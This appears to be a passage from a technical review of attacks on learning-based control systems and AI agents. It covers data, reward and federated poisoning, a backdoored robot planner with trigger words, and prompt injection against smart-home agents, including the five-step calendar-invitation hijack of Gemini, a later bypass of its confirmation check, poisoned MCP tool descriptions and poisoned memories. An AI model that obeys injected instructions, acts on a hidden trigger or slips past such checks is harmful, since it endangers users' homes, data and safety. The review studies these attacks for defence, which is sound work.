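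The 2021 paper instead trains the adversary against the current policy, then trains the policy against that adversary, and repeats the cycle. Memory also helps, because a controller can use earlier observations to recognize that the latest one is implausible. In the grid with the traps, a controller that used its history almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

The table gives scores for the four-legged robot and a simulated two-legged runner. The worst attack is the most damaging of six types, with errors of up to 0.15 in each input. The smoothness penalty, explained below, discourages sharp changes in the policy's action.

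| Training | Four-legged robot, no attack | Four-legged robot, worst attack | Runner, no attack | Runner, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Against a simpler adversary | 3,469 | −672 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Against a learned adversary, with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Learned adversary, memory and smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

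The combination in the last row lowers the normal score by 6% for the four-legged robot and 13% for the runner. Under the worst attack, it scores about two thirds of what ordinary training achieves with no attack. The researchers trained new adversaries against each finished policy, so these results reflect an attacker who can practise on the defended system, though a stronger attack may still exist.

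Alternating training nearly eliminated the effect of a learned adversary on the house battery. But the resulting policy used more electricity in normal operation, and under some gradient-based attacks it used more than the undefended policy did. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore don't recommend the training as a general defence against gradient-based attacks on a home battery, though they think it could make sense for a large storage plant. The training helped more against the attack that used an imitation of the policy.

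The training adversary in that test could alter the outdoor temperature by 16% of its range and the electricity price by 52%, far more than the 3% used in the hard-to-detect attack. Training against smaller errors might have had smaller drawbacks.

### Smoother policies and certified bounds

The smoothness penalty applies directly to the policy. For each state s visited in training, an algorithm searches B(s) for the observation that would change the action most, and the penalty grows with the size of that change.

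Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. The reward lost to the worst adversary is at most α × D, where D is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the policy's action probabilities for a true observation and a permitted false one. The constant is

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward in one step

The theorem supports the general idea, but its bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 200 in total. The bound is therefore useful only if D is below about 0.01.

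The penalty's effect on performance without an attack varies greatly. It halved the runner's score, but a simulated humanoid scored 6,624 with it and 5,271 without it. Under the strongest attack tried in 2020, the humanoid trained with the penalty still scored 6,074, compared with 884 for the ordinary policy. Some results from that year have since proved too optimistic. A walking robot trained with the penalty scored 3,668 under the best older attack, but only 2,908 under the learned adversary.

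Some equipment can be protected more simply by limiting the controller to a fixed set of actions. The battery policy with 20 actions performed almost as well in normal operation as the one with a continuous range of rates, and the attacks affected it much less. A small error in an observation often doesn't change which fixed level the controller chooses, though it can when the decision is close, as in the defrosting example.

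A certified bound is a proof that permitted errors cannot change an action, or cannot change it by more than a stated amount. An algorithm passes the whole set B(s) through the network and calculates outer limits on its possible outputs. Because the proof covers every error in the set, it holds even if the attacker knows the policy and the defence completely.

In tests on four video games, Zhang and colleagues could not certify that any action of an ordinary policy, or of one with simple adversarial training, would stay the same under attack. One policy trained with a smoothness penalty also had no certified actions, yet it kept a perfect score in Pong under attack. Surviving the available attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, but a policy without certified actions isn't necessarily easy to mislead.

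The cold room's limit of 0.24°C is also a certificate, and it covers the whole run rather than a single action. Like any certificate, it holds only for errors up to a given size. Radio interference from a metre away shifted an incubator's reading by 8.5°C, so a proof for errors of up to 0.3°C would not apply to that attack.

### Repairing the observation

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its inputs. Xiong and colleagues put two neural networks in front of the policy. The first learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags any sequence it can't reproduce closely, much like a residual test. The second then estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on that estimate. Both networks learn from recordings, some with false readings added afterwards, so training them doesn't require attacking a running machine.

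The repaired policies kept 91–100% of their normal scores. In one case, a learned attack reduced the runner's score to 1,017 without the defence but only to 8,174 with it. Repair had a higher average score under attack than alternating training in six of ten combinations of robot and learning algorithm, and a higher worst score in five. Its weakest result was for a four-legged robot, which scored 5,538 normally but 1,042 under one attack.

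The detector also intervenes when nothing is wrong. Its accuracy on normal data was at least 95%, but a 5% error rate in a cold room with one reading a minute would mean 72 unnecessary repairs a day. These repairs do little harm if the estimates are good.

Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence and try to deceive the detector and the policy together. In the worst case, the defended score fell by a further 28%. In other cases it rose, once by 63%. An informed attacker could have reused the older, more damaging attack, so these increases suggest that the attackers' search failed to find the most damaging errors. A better search might cause a loss of more than 28%.

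Repair also depends on redundancy among the measurements. In Gupta and Yang's pendulum task, the measurements include both the sine and the cosine of the angle, whose squares must add up to 1. If an attacker falsifies only the sine, the squares no longer add up to 1, and a network can learn to move the pair back to a possible combination. Gupta and Yang report that this works very well for bounded errors. But if the attacker can falsify both values consistently, the pair matches a different possible angle, and only other measurements, such as the speed of rotation, could reveal the error.

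## How can a system be corrupted through the data it learns from?

Poisoning corrupts the data, feedback or updates that a model learns from, so the effect stays in the model after the attacker has gone. False readings, by contrast, mislead a trained controller only while they last. An attacker can poison a model in four ways, which require different kinds of access.

| Route | What the attacker must control | How long the effect lasts |
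|---|---|---|
| False records or labels | Some of the training examples, or the process that labels them | Until somebody retrains the model without them |
| False rewards or costs | The signal that scores the controller's actions while it learns | Until the controller relearns from true scores |
| Malicious updates in federated learning | One or more of the devices that train a shared model | Until honest updates cancel it, if they ever do |
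| Backdoored model | The training of a model, or its training data, at a supplier | As long as the model stays in use |

An attacker can also poison the notes that an assistant stores between conversations, which involves no training at all.

### A few false records

Suppose a learned policy sets the cold room's compressor share to the average in past records at the same temperature. A year of minute-by-minute records has 525,600 entries, and the room might be at 10°C in only 20 of them, each with a compressor share of 1.00. If an attacker changes 15 of those 20 shares to 0, the average falls to 0.25, which keeps the room at 10°C.

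The attacker has altered about 0.003% of the year's data. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen minutes has only about a 4% chance of including a minute at 10°C, so the policy would probably pass with a perfect score. A real learner would also draw on records at 9 and 11°C, and the attacker would have to alter more records. But dangerous conditions are usually rare, so an attacker can corrupt what a system learns about them by altering relatively few records.

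Poisoned data can also cause damage after the original model has been replaced. Cherappa and colleagues point out that retraining on corrupted labels can strengthen the attacker's intended behaviour from one version to the next. A short period of poisoned data can affect alarm thresholds too, if engineers calibrate them on data from that period.

### Systems that keep learning from their own sensors

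Training often continues after installation so that the model keeps up with changes such as worn door seals. If a system learns from its own sensors, anyone who can falsify a sensor's readings can also alter the system's training data, and usually no engineer reviews that data first.

In the cold room, a thermometer that read 6°C low produced a steady residual of −0.12°C, which a cumulative test could detect. If the detector re-estimates the heat leakage every night from the day's readings, an attacker can avoid this test by increasing the error by 0.5°C a day. Each increase shifts the residual by only 0.01°C, too little for the test to detect, and the nightly update removes the shift by lowering the leakage coefficient. After 12 days, the thermometer reads 6°C low, the coefficient has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0125, and the residual is zero. If the attacker then stops and the room returns to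 a true 4°C, the residual becomes +0.12°C and the detector raises a false alarm.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five learners that update continuously, each a decision tree or a group of trees. The learners were used for intrusion detection, or telling attacks from normal network traffic, on IoTID20, a public collection of IoT traffic. In one attack, the researchers mislabelled a chosen share of the training records. Their defence, adversarial training, adds to each batch of training data an extra copy altered by the same kind of attack.

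The table gives accuracy without and with the defence.

| Learner | No poisoning | 40% of labels wrong | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.058 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 → 0.942 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.703 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 → 0.429 | 0.191 → 0.296 | 0.058 → 0.543 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 → 0.112 | 0.286 → 0.153 | 0.055 → 0.906 |
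| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 → 0.123 | 0.839 → 0.076 | 0.058 → 0.058 |

Nwokoye and colleagues emphasise that Streaming Random Patches, with the defence applied, reached an accuracy of 0.906 when every label was wrong. However, the same defence cut that learner's accuracy from 0.936 to 0.112 on unpoisoned data. If the data have only two labels, as the scores suggest, both results probably have the same cause. The defence's extra copy of each record would then carry the opposite label, which restores the true label for wrongly labelled records but poisons clean data. An attacker who flips every label is unrealistic, and with 40% of labels wrong the defence made four of the five learners worse.

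Without poisoning or a defence, three of the five learners had an accuracy of 0.942, a precision of 0.888 and an F1 of 0.914. A detector that gave every record the more common label would have exactly the same scores, so these three may never have learned to recognise attacks.

Random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range did much less harm than wrong labels. Noise in 40% of the records lowered the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging to 0.607, and here the defence restored it to 0.904. The researchers also ran drift detectors, which look for changes in a learner's error rate, but these were little use for finding poisoned records. In the noise test with the most alarms, one of the 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record, and in the label tests none did. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and tests of statistical significance to future work.

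Poisoning has been tested far more often on intrusion detectors than on controllers, probably because labelled network traffic is easy to obtain and a classifier can be tested without a system to control. Results from detectors don't transfer directly to controllers, because mislabelling a network packet is a single error, while a wrong command also changes the temperature from which the next command starts.

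### False rewards

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can falsify the reward or, equivalently, the cost that scores each action. Huang and Zhu (2019) analyse this attack on Q-learning in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*. Q-learning estimates a value Q for each state-action pair, equal to the immediate cost plus discounted future costs. The policy then picks the action with the lowest Q.

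If the system calculates the cost from a sensor, an attacker can corrupt the cost by spoofing the sensor, without access to the cost signal itself. Huang and Zhu give the example of a drone that is rewarded for approaching a destination, as measured by satellite positioning.

Q-learning provably still converges if the false costs are bounded and the same action in the same state always receives the same false cost. Training therefore appears to succeed but produces a policy that is optimal for the wrong costs. Engineers who check only for convergence would not notice the problem.

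Small falsifications, however, can't produce the attacker's policy. If every cost is off by at most δ and the discount factor is γ, then Q is off by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

Suppose that at 10°C, running the compressor has a Q of 20, leaving it off has a Q of 26, and γ is 0.9. False costs can raise the first value and lower the second by at most 10 × δ each, so leaving the compressor off can't end up with the lower Q unless δ exceeds 0.3. An operator who recalculates the costs from independent measurements and finds that none was off by more than 0.3 can rule out this reversal.

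Above the limit, an attacker may have a lot of freedom. Huang and Zhu give conditions under which false costs in only some of the states can produce any policy the attacker wants. Their case study involves controlling a water reservoir, but only in simulation.

A controller that returns to learning from true costs may recover slowly, because Q-learning gives later experience less and less weight so that its estimates settle. If the nth update has a weight of 1/n, the estimate of an immediate cost is the average of all the signals so far, so 1,000 true signals after 1,000 false ones remove only half of the error. If training has ended, the policy doesn't recover until somebody retrains it.

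### One malicious device among ten

Federated learning lets an organization, such as a chain of shops, train a shared model without collecting all its data in one place. Each device trains on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a server, which combines the changes and returns the new model to every device. An attacker who controls one device can send the server any change without falsifying the device's readings.

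Suppose ten devices each send a change for one parameter. Nine honest devices send +1 and the tenth sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one device has reversed the direction of learning for all ten. The median, the middle of the sorted values, stays at +1 whatever the tenth device sends. So does the trimmed mean, which here leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. *XFED* (2026) describes how a server applies such a rule to each parameter separately.

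This works so well because the honest devices agree, but real sites differ. Suppose five of the nine honest shops have sound door seals and send 0, while the other four have worn seals and send +10. The honest mean is 4.4. By choosing what to send, the attacker can move the median anywhere between 0 and 5, and the trimmed mean between 3.75 and 5. It can reach either end of both ranges by copying an honest shop's update, and no test of the values can tell the copy from the original.

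Even without an attacker, the median for the nine honest shops is 0, so the shops with worn seals receive a model that does not meet their needs. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes a similar problem in which rules that filter out unusual updates also reject legitimate ones from sites with unusual data.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposes a partial remedy. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything.) The server averages the updates in small random groups, which makes them more alike, and then takes the median of the group averages. According to a theorem restated in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023), the method's expected squared error is at most proportional to the product of the number of parameters, the share of malicious devices and the average squared distance between honest updates.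 If honest updates are twice as far apart, the bound is four times as large. The theorem requires that fewer than half of the devices are malicious.

Grouping can also increase the share of corrupted inputs. If two of ten devices are malicious and the server forms five pairs, the attackers can corrupt two of the five averages, or 40%, even though they control only 20% of the devices. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such preparatory steps take more computation and can lower the share of attackers that a rule tolerates.

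*PoCQ* (2026) found the same weaknesses in experiments that tested several rules with four malicious devices among 20. When the malicious devices reversed the sign of their updates, the median and the trimmed mean lost about nine percentage points of accuracy. Krum, a rule that adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, averaged only 46% accuracy when the devices' data differed, because no single device had representative data. When the malicious updates stayed within the range of honest ones, plain averaging without any defence was the most accurate, because the attackers did less harm than the occasional rejection of an honest update.

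*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) compared methods for combining model updates in IoT edge networks, using three datasets, three types of attack and up to 40% malicious devices. Plain averaging gave almost random results when malicious updates were very large, while the robust rules (Krum, the median and the trimmed mean) lost accuracy when the devices' data differed. FedTether gives an update less weight the further it lies from the median but ignores small deviations. In the developer's own tests, it beat the robust rules by 42 percentage points in the best case and matched plain averaging under stealthy attacks. Both studies measured the accuracy of a shared model's answers but did not include a plant that reacted to them.

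How long federated poisoning lasts depends partly on its consistency. *XFED* describes the PoisonedFL attack, which pushes the model in the same direction every round, whereas the effects of earlier attacks partly cancelled out over time. A hundred pushes of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 10, but in random directions they typically add up to about 1. Once the attacker leaves, honest updates can gradually correct behaviour that their own data cover, but they probably won't correct a response to a trigger that never occurs in those data.

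### Why privacy makes inspection harder

The updates that a device sends can reveal information about its data, so some systems hide them. In secure aggregation, the devices add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. In the example with nine updates of +1 and one of −19, the server could calculate only the total, −10. Ten devices that each sent −1 would give the same total. The server therefore can't use the total to detect a malicious device, and it can't calculate a median without the individual updates.

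Some methods try to avoid the conflict between inspecting updates and keeping them private. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes one that recovers after an attack without examining individual updates, so it can still use secure aggregation. In a test where one malicious device out of 12 sent random noise, the method recovered, while median aggregation reached only about 60% accuracy. The trimmed mean also resisted the attack, but it has to sort the individual updates. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) works with encrypted updates and reports better results than an undefended baseline at an attack rate of 50%, but it again concerns intrusion detection.

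### A robot planner with hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built one into systems that plan a robot's actions. These planners turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for the robot to carry out.

Many robots use a general language model on a central server and adapt it to a kitchen or a warehouse with a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that the system places before each request. The researchers put the backdoor into the soft prompt and left the central model unchanged, although some press reports say the language model itself was compromised. An attacker must supply the soft prompt's training data or control its training, and later get a trigger word into a request, but doesn't need access to the robot's hardware. According to Gadget's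 *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this attack realistic because many robotics companies may use models that someone else trained.

The training set contained 5,000 household tasks. For each of two trigger words, the researchers took 10% of the clean data, added the word and substituted a harmful plan. They tested seven open models, from GPT2-Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. With a trigger in the request, the attack success rate was 97–100%. This is the average share of the harmful steps that appear in the plan, so a plan that fetches a knife but doesn't use it counts as two-thirds successful. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the output was free of harmful steps.

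A test of normal performance would probably have missed the backdoor. In a household simulator, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate on six ordinary tasks with the backdoor than without it. Results on individual tasks varied more. One model's success at turning on a light fell from 51.5% to 25.0%, but other scores rose by as much, so an operator could easily have mistaken the drop for normal variation. The researchers also ran a triggered plan on a real robot arm, which cut a toy hand instead of an apple.

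Typing random words is also a poor way to find a backdoor whose trigger words were chosen by optimisation. When the researchers planted ten such words, other words set off the harmful plan only 2.5% of the time, compared with up to 71.6% for ten words chosen by hand. The study covers only household tasks and open models, and leaves defences to later work.

### PROTEA, a checker for plans

The same group then built a defence that examines the plan itself, regardless of how harmful steps got into it. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to judge the plan one action at a time, given a list of the relevant objects. After each safe action, another call to the model updates a description of the surroundings, which is used with the earlier actions to judge the next one. This can reveal harm that no single step shows, as when a robot puts medicine into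 a box and later throws the box away. A plan of 12 safe steps takes about 24 calls to the model.

To test the checker, the researchers started from 750 harmless household plans and inserted 91 harmful behaviours they wrote by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed harmful plans.

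| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

For these three models, checking step by step mainly added false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmless rose from about 7% to 31%. The model flagged a robot for approaching a bin, for example, or for switching on a second light. Three other models had missed many harmful plans when they saw the whole plan, with recall between 0.51 and 0.79, and PROTEA improved their recall substantially. Which method is better therefore depends on the model used as the judge, and newer models might give different results.

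In Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both studies, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate". That seems fair for this dataset, but the harmful plans came from the researchers' insertions, not from a backdoored planner, so the test doesn't show how many MuTRAP plans the checker would stop. Nearly all plans in daily use would also be harmless, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms than in the test. The checker also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the description of the surroundings is true. If a false reading shows 4°C in a cold room that is at 10°C, a plan to stop the compressor for an hour may look harmless.

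### Checks before a retrained model goes live

Provenance records, which show where and when each training example was collected, make poisoning easier to repair but don't prevent it. If a technician finds that somebody tampered with one thermometer in March, the operator can delete that thermometer's readings from March onwards and keep the rest of the data. The records help only after somebody has discovered the tampering, because examples from a spoofed thermometer still have a genuine origin. Likewise, a signature on a model file shows who released the model but not what it learned.

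Data screening removes examples that look implausible, so it works best against crude poisoning. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes an attack on text classifiers in which every poisoned example has a correct label and natural wording, so neither reveals the poisoning. Screening can also remove genuine data. In the cold room, all 20 records at 10°C are unusual, and a filter that deletes unusual records would remove the five genuine ones along with the 15 false ones.

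A held-out check tests the new model on trusted data that was not used in training. Cherappa and colleagues recommend repeating such checks on the server in federated systems, and some aggregation rules use a small trusted dataset to evaluate each update. The range of conditions tested matters more than the number of examples. Testing the cold room's policy at every tenth of a degree from 0 to 20°C takes only 201 tests and would reveal the wrong answer at 10°C, which a random sample of 1,000 minutes would probably miss.

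This approach becomes impractical when a model has many inputs, and it can't rule out a backdoor. The triggers in the main MuTRAP tests consisted of two tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs. Cherappa and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on clean data is not enough to detect poisoning or backdoors. Trying a new model in a few rooms first can limit the damage from faults that appear quickly, but it would also miss a dormant trigger.

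If a model is corrupted, the operator can restore an earlier version. This requires a copy stored before the poisoning began, along with its thresholds and calibration values. In the example of the detector that updates every night, going back one week from the twelfth day would restore a model with five days of poisoning and a leakage coefficient of about 0.017 instead of 0.02. The operator also has to remove the false records, or the next round of training will reproduce the fault.

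A backdoored module from a supplier may never have had a clean version to restore. Repairing it may not work either. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ-роботів можна запрограмувати на небезпечні дії*, a news summary of the MuTRAP study, removing the backdoor usually destroys the module's ability to carry out ordinary household commands. The operator would then have to train a replacement on data of known origin.

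## How are language-model agents that control devices hijacked?

An attacker can hijack a language-model agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or a delivery note. If the agent follows those instructions, the attacker doesn't need to tamper with its model, training data or sensors. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that prompt injection has ranked first in the organisation OWASP's list of security risks for language-model applications since the list first appeared in 2023.

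### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to supply its input and carry out its output. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) describes this setup in HomeBench, a smart-home benchmark. The program writes one long text that lists the devices in each room, their current state and the values they accept, such as a bedroom light at brightness 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. It adds the functions the model may use and, at the end, the user's request. The model replies with machine instructions for the devices.

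Many agents work in a loop. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested agents on Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for controlling household devices. In one of their methods, the model reasons, acts and reads the result before acting again. The result might be a device's status, but for an agent with more tools it might also be an email or a web page.

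The cold room's agent, for example, reads the delivery note to decide when to lower the setpoint. If the note also contained an instruction to hold the room at 10°C, the model would receive it in the same way as the delivery time.

Developers can mark which text comes from the user and train the model to ignore instructions in any other text. But the model processes all the text as one sequence, and training only makes it likely that the model will ignore those instructions. *AutoPI* reports that models still fail to separate instructions from data.

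### A calendar invitation that switches on a boiler

The best-documented attack on real household devices is by Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini models, using only their own accounts and homes. In these assistants, a central model called the orchestrator plans each task and passes the steps to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for household devices. The attack has five steps:

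1. The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title.
2. The user asks the assistant about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent reads the title and returns it to the orchestrator with the other events.
4. The orchestrator takes the title as an instruction to wait for an ordinary phrase, such as "thank you", and then use the household agent.
5. The user thanks the assistant, and the boiler switches on or a window opens.

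Google had partly separated the agents, so that only the orchestrator could start one and each agent's working text was private. But the calendar agent's output, including the hidden instructions, still went to the orchestrator. Because of the delay, the boiler started in response to a new message from the user, some time after the assistant had read the invitation.

The attacker needs the user's email address but no special equipment or access to the model. The user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar, though a colleague or former friend may get past a stricter setting.

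Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in five classes. They rated the risk of each scenario, then rated it again assuming developers had adopted a set of mitigations.

| Threat class | What happens | Scenarios and risk, before → after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The hidden text changes the assistant's replies in one conversation | Offensive replies (high → low), spam (medium → very low), phishing (very high → medium) |
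| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters the assistant's stored memory | Disinformation (low → very low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium → very low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent acts | Opening windows (critical → medium), switching on the boiler (high → low), switching the lights (high → low) |
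| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium → very low), locating the user (high → low), streaming video of the user (critical → medium), stealing meeting details (very high → medium), stealing emails (critical → medium), a self-spreading worm (critical → medium) |

The evidence for the scenarios varies. The study relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration for the disinformation scenario, and it presents the worm as something an attacker could build from the email-theft attack.

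### What the 73% measures

Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. This figure is the share of scenarios to which they gave one of their top ratings, though press readers could easily mistake it for the rate at which attacks succeed. Their own list has ten such scenarios out of 14, or 71%.

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks need only a laptop (3), ordinary computing skills (2), no particular timing (3), the user's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common action by the user (2). These scores average 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often an attempt works.

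The scale is also designed for private users. The boiler's impact is rated as moderate, while a loss of more than $10,000 is rated as critical. A shop might well lose that much if the same kind of attack spoiled a cold room full of fish.

The lower ratings in the table apply when five mitigations are used together: isolating the agents from one another, checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules, comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without outside content, asking the user to confirm, and limiting how many tools one request can trigger. Nassi and colleagues judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise (1), a cluster of processors (1), details of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The other two scores stay the same, so the average of the six falls to 1.17.

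That average is just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores would raise it to 1.33 and move the risk of an opened window from medium back to high. The researchers did not test whether the mitigations make attacks this difficult.

### Google's fixes and a second attack

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added or strengthened confirmations for sensitive actions, including device control, the removal of suspicious links, and a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. Google says it tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. When the attacks became public that August, Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* called such attacks "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

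The same month, the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported a new attack to Google. The hidden instructions arrived in notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the researchers again controlled household devices through Google Home. Google fixed the problem in mid-November 2025 by improving its classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. SafeBreach (2026) published the details the following June.

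The new confirmation check had blocked the old method. Yair concluded from his tests that the check uses both the user's "yes" and the assistant's last message to determine whether the "yes" makes sense as permission. The Hacker News (2026) reports that delayed instructions failed every time when nothing in the conversation had led up to them. The new attack succeeded because the check accepted as genuine authorisation an exchange that the user took for harmless conversation.

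Yair succeeded without access to the assistant's internals. His success doesn't disprove the lower ratings, because he attacked Google's defences rather than the full set that the 2025 study proposed. But it now seems optimistic to assume that an attacker would need a cluster of processors and details of the defences.

### Speech from a television, text on a screen

An assistant with a microphone or camera also picks up words that aren't addressed to it. Somebody on television may say "turn off the lights", or a person may mention an appliance to a friend. Besides using the laser-borne voice commands described earlier, an attacker could exploit this by playing a recording or putting up a sign.

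In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell such content from a genuine command. They acted out 19 scenarios in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Seven involved speech meant for someone else, three involved television or on-screen content, and four involved possible health emergencies, such as a real fall and a yoga pose that resembles one. Two contained genuine commands, and in one the occupants had conflicting wishes. The last two were still images that tested only whether models could tell if a room was occupied.

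In the other 17 cases, the system had to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. Acting was right in only three, the two commands and the real fall, so a system that never acts would score 82% (14 of 17). In daily life it would score even higher. If only ten of 1,000 such moments in a home called for action, it would score 99%.

| System | Acted when it should not (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) | Accuracy |
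|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Traditional detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 | 18% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 | 6% |
| Three specialised model roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Text model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 3 | 65% |

The three specialised roles considered who was being spoken to, whether the action was safe and whether anyone had authorised it. Together they blocked everything, so their 82% does not show good judgement. All nine set-ups that used a model, including variants not shown here, missed the real fall. Giving the vision model the transcript made it less safe, apparently because the transcript contained errors.

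Zhang and colleagues noted what traditional detectors for wake words, body poses or on-screen text would do, instead of running them. Every scenario contained something that would trigger a detector, so they counted the detectors as acting every time. Real detectors would miss some events.

The pilot is small, and a single scenario changes the middle column by 33 percentage points. The models tested were fairly small open ones, and larger commercial models might refuse fewer genuine commands. Only three scenarios involve television or on-screen content, so the pilot is better evidence about ordinary misunderstandings than about a determined attacker. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests deliberate injections on robots, using five styles of persuasion, but only in a simulator that does not model fire, injury or damage.

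### Poisoned tool descriptions

Agents increasingly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *MCPTox* (2025) explains that each tool server sends the agent plain-language descriptions of its tools, which the agent's software adds to the model's input. Whoever writes a description can therefore hide instructions in it, and the agent may follow them without ever using the tool described.

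*MCPTox* tested poisoned descriptions with genuine tools from 45 real servers and found attack success rates of up to 72%. Success also depends on the program that connects the agent to its tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven such programs and found success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Reviewing a server before connecting it offers limited protection, because MCP does not tie a description to a fixed version. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that a server can behave differently after its audit.

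Those tests mainly concern data and computer accounts. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) covers physical devices. It presents a detector for smart homes, tested on an emulated home and a small physical test bench. The attacks include adding a malicious tool server, unlocking a door at night and silencing an alarm. The detector ignores the wording of prompts and looks at the sequence of tool calls, since switching off a siren and then unlocking a door is suspicious even if each call is legitimate. It raised alerts in under a second on a small home server. The results concern detection and do not show how often a poisoned tool description would get a real lock to open. *SEAL* (2026) still describes the threat of tool poisoning in realistic settings as an open question.

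### Poisoned memories

Some assistants store notes between conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two formulas. After session t, the system updates its memory M from the record τ of everything that happened in the session:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before each session, it retrieves the stored material that seems relevant to the user's new request xₜ:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The record τ includes every document the agent read. If a delivery note in March states that the shop now keeps fish at 10°C, U may store this as a fact, and ρ may retrieve it before every later fish delivery. By then the note is gone, and the false claim looks like the agent's own knowledge.

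*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory only partly. Some published attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that several require direct access to the memory or the user's account. Another works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would prevent it.

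The main evidence for assistants that control devices again comes from Gemini. SecurityWeek reports that the notification attack could poison Gemini's long-term memory and give the attacker lasting control. It lists this separately from the control of household devices, so it is unclear whether a stored instruction ever operated a device in a later conversation.

### Classifiers and attackers who adapt

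An injection classifier is a model that looks for hidden instructions and removes or blocks them. It is easy to add and stops known attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through. If a classifier had a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

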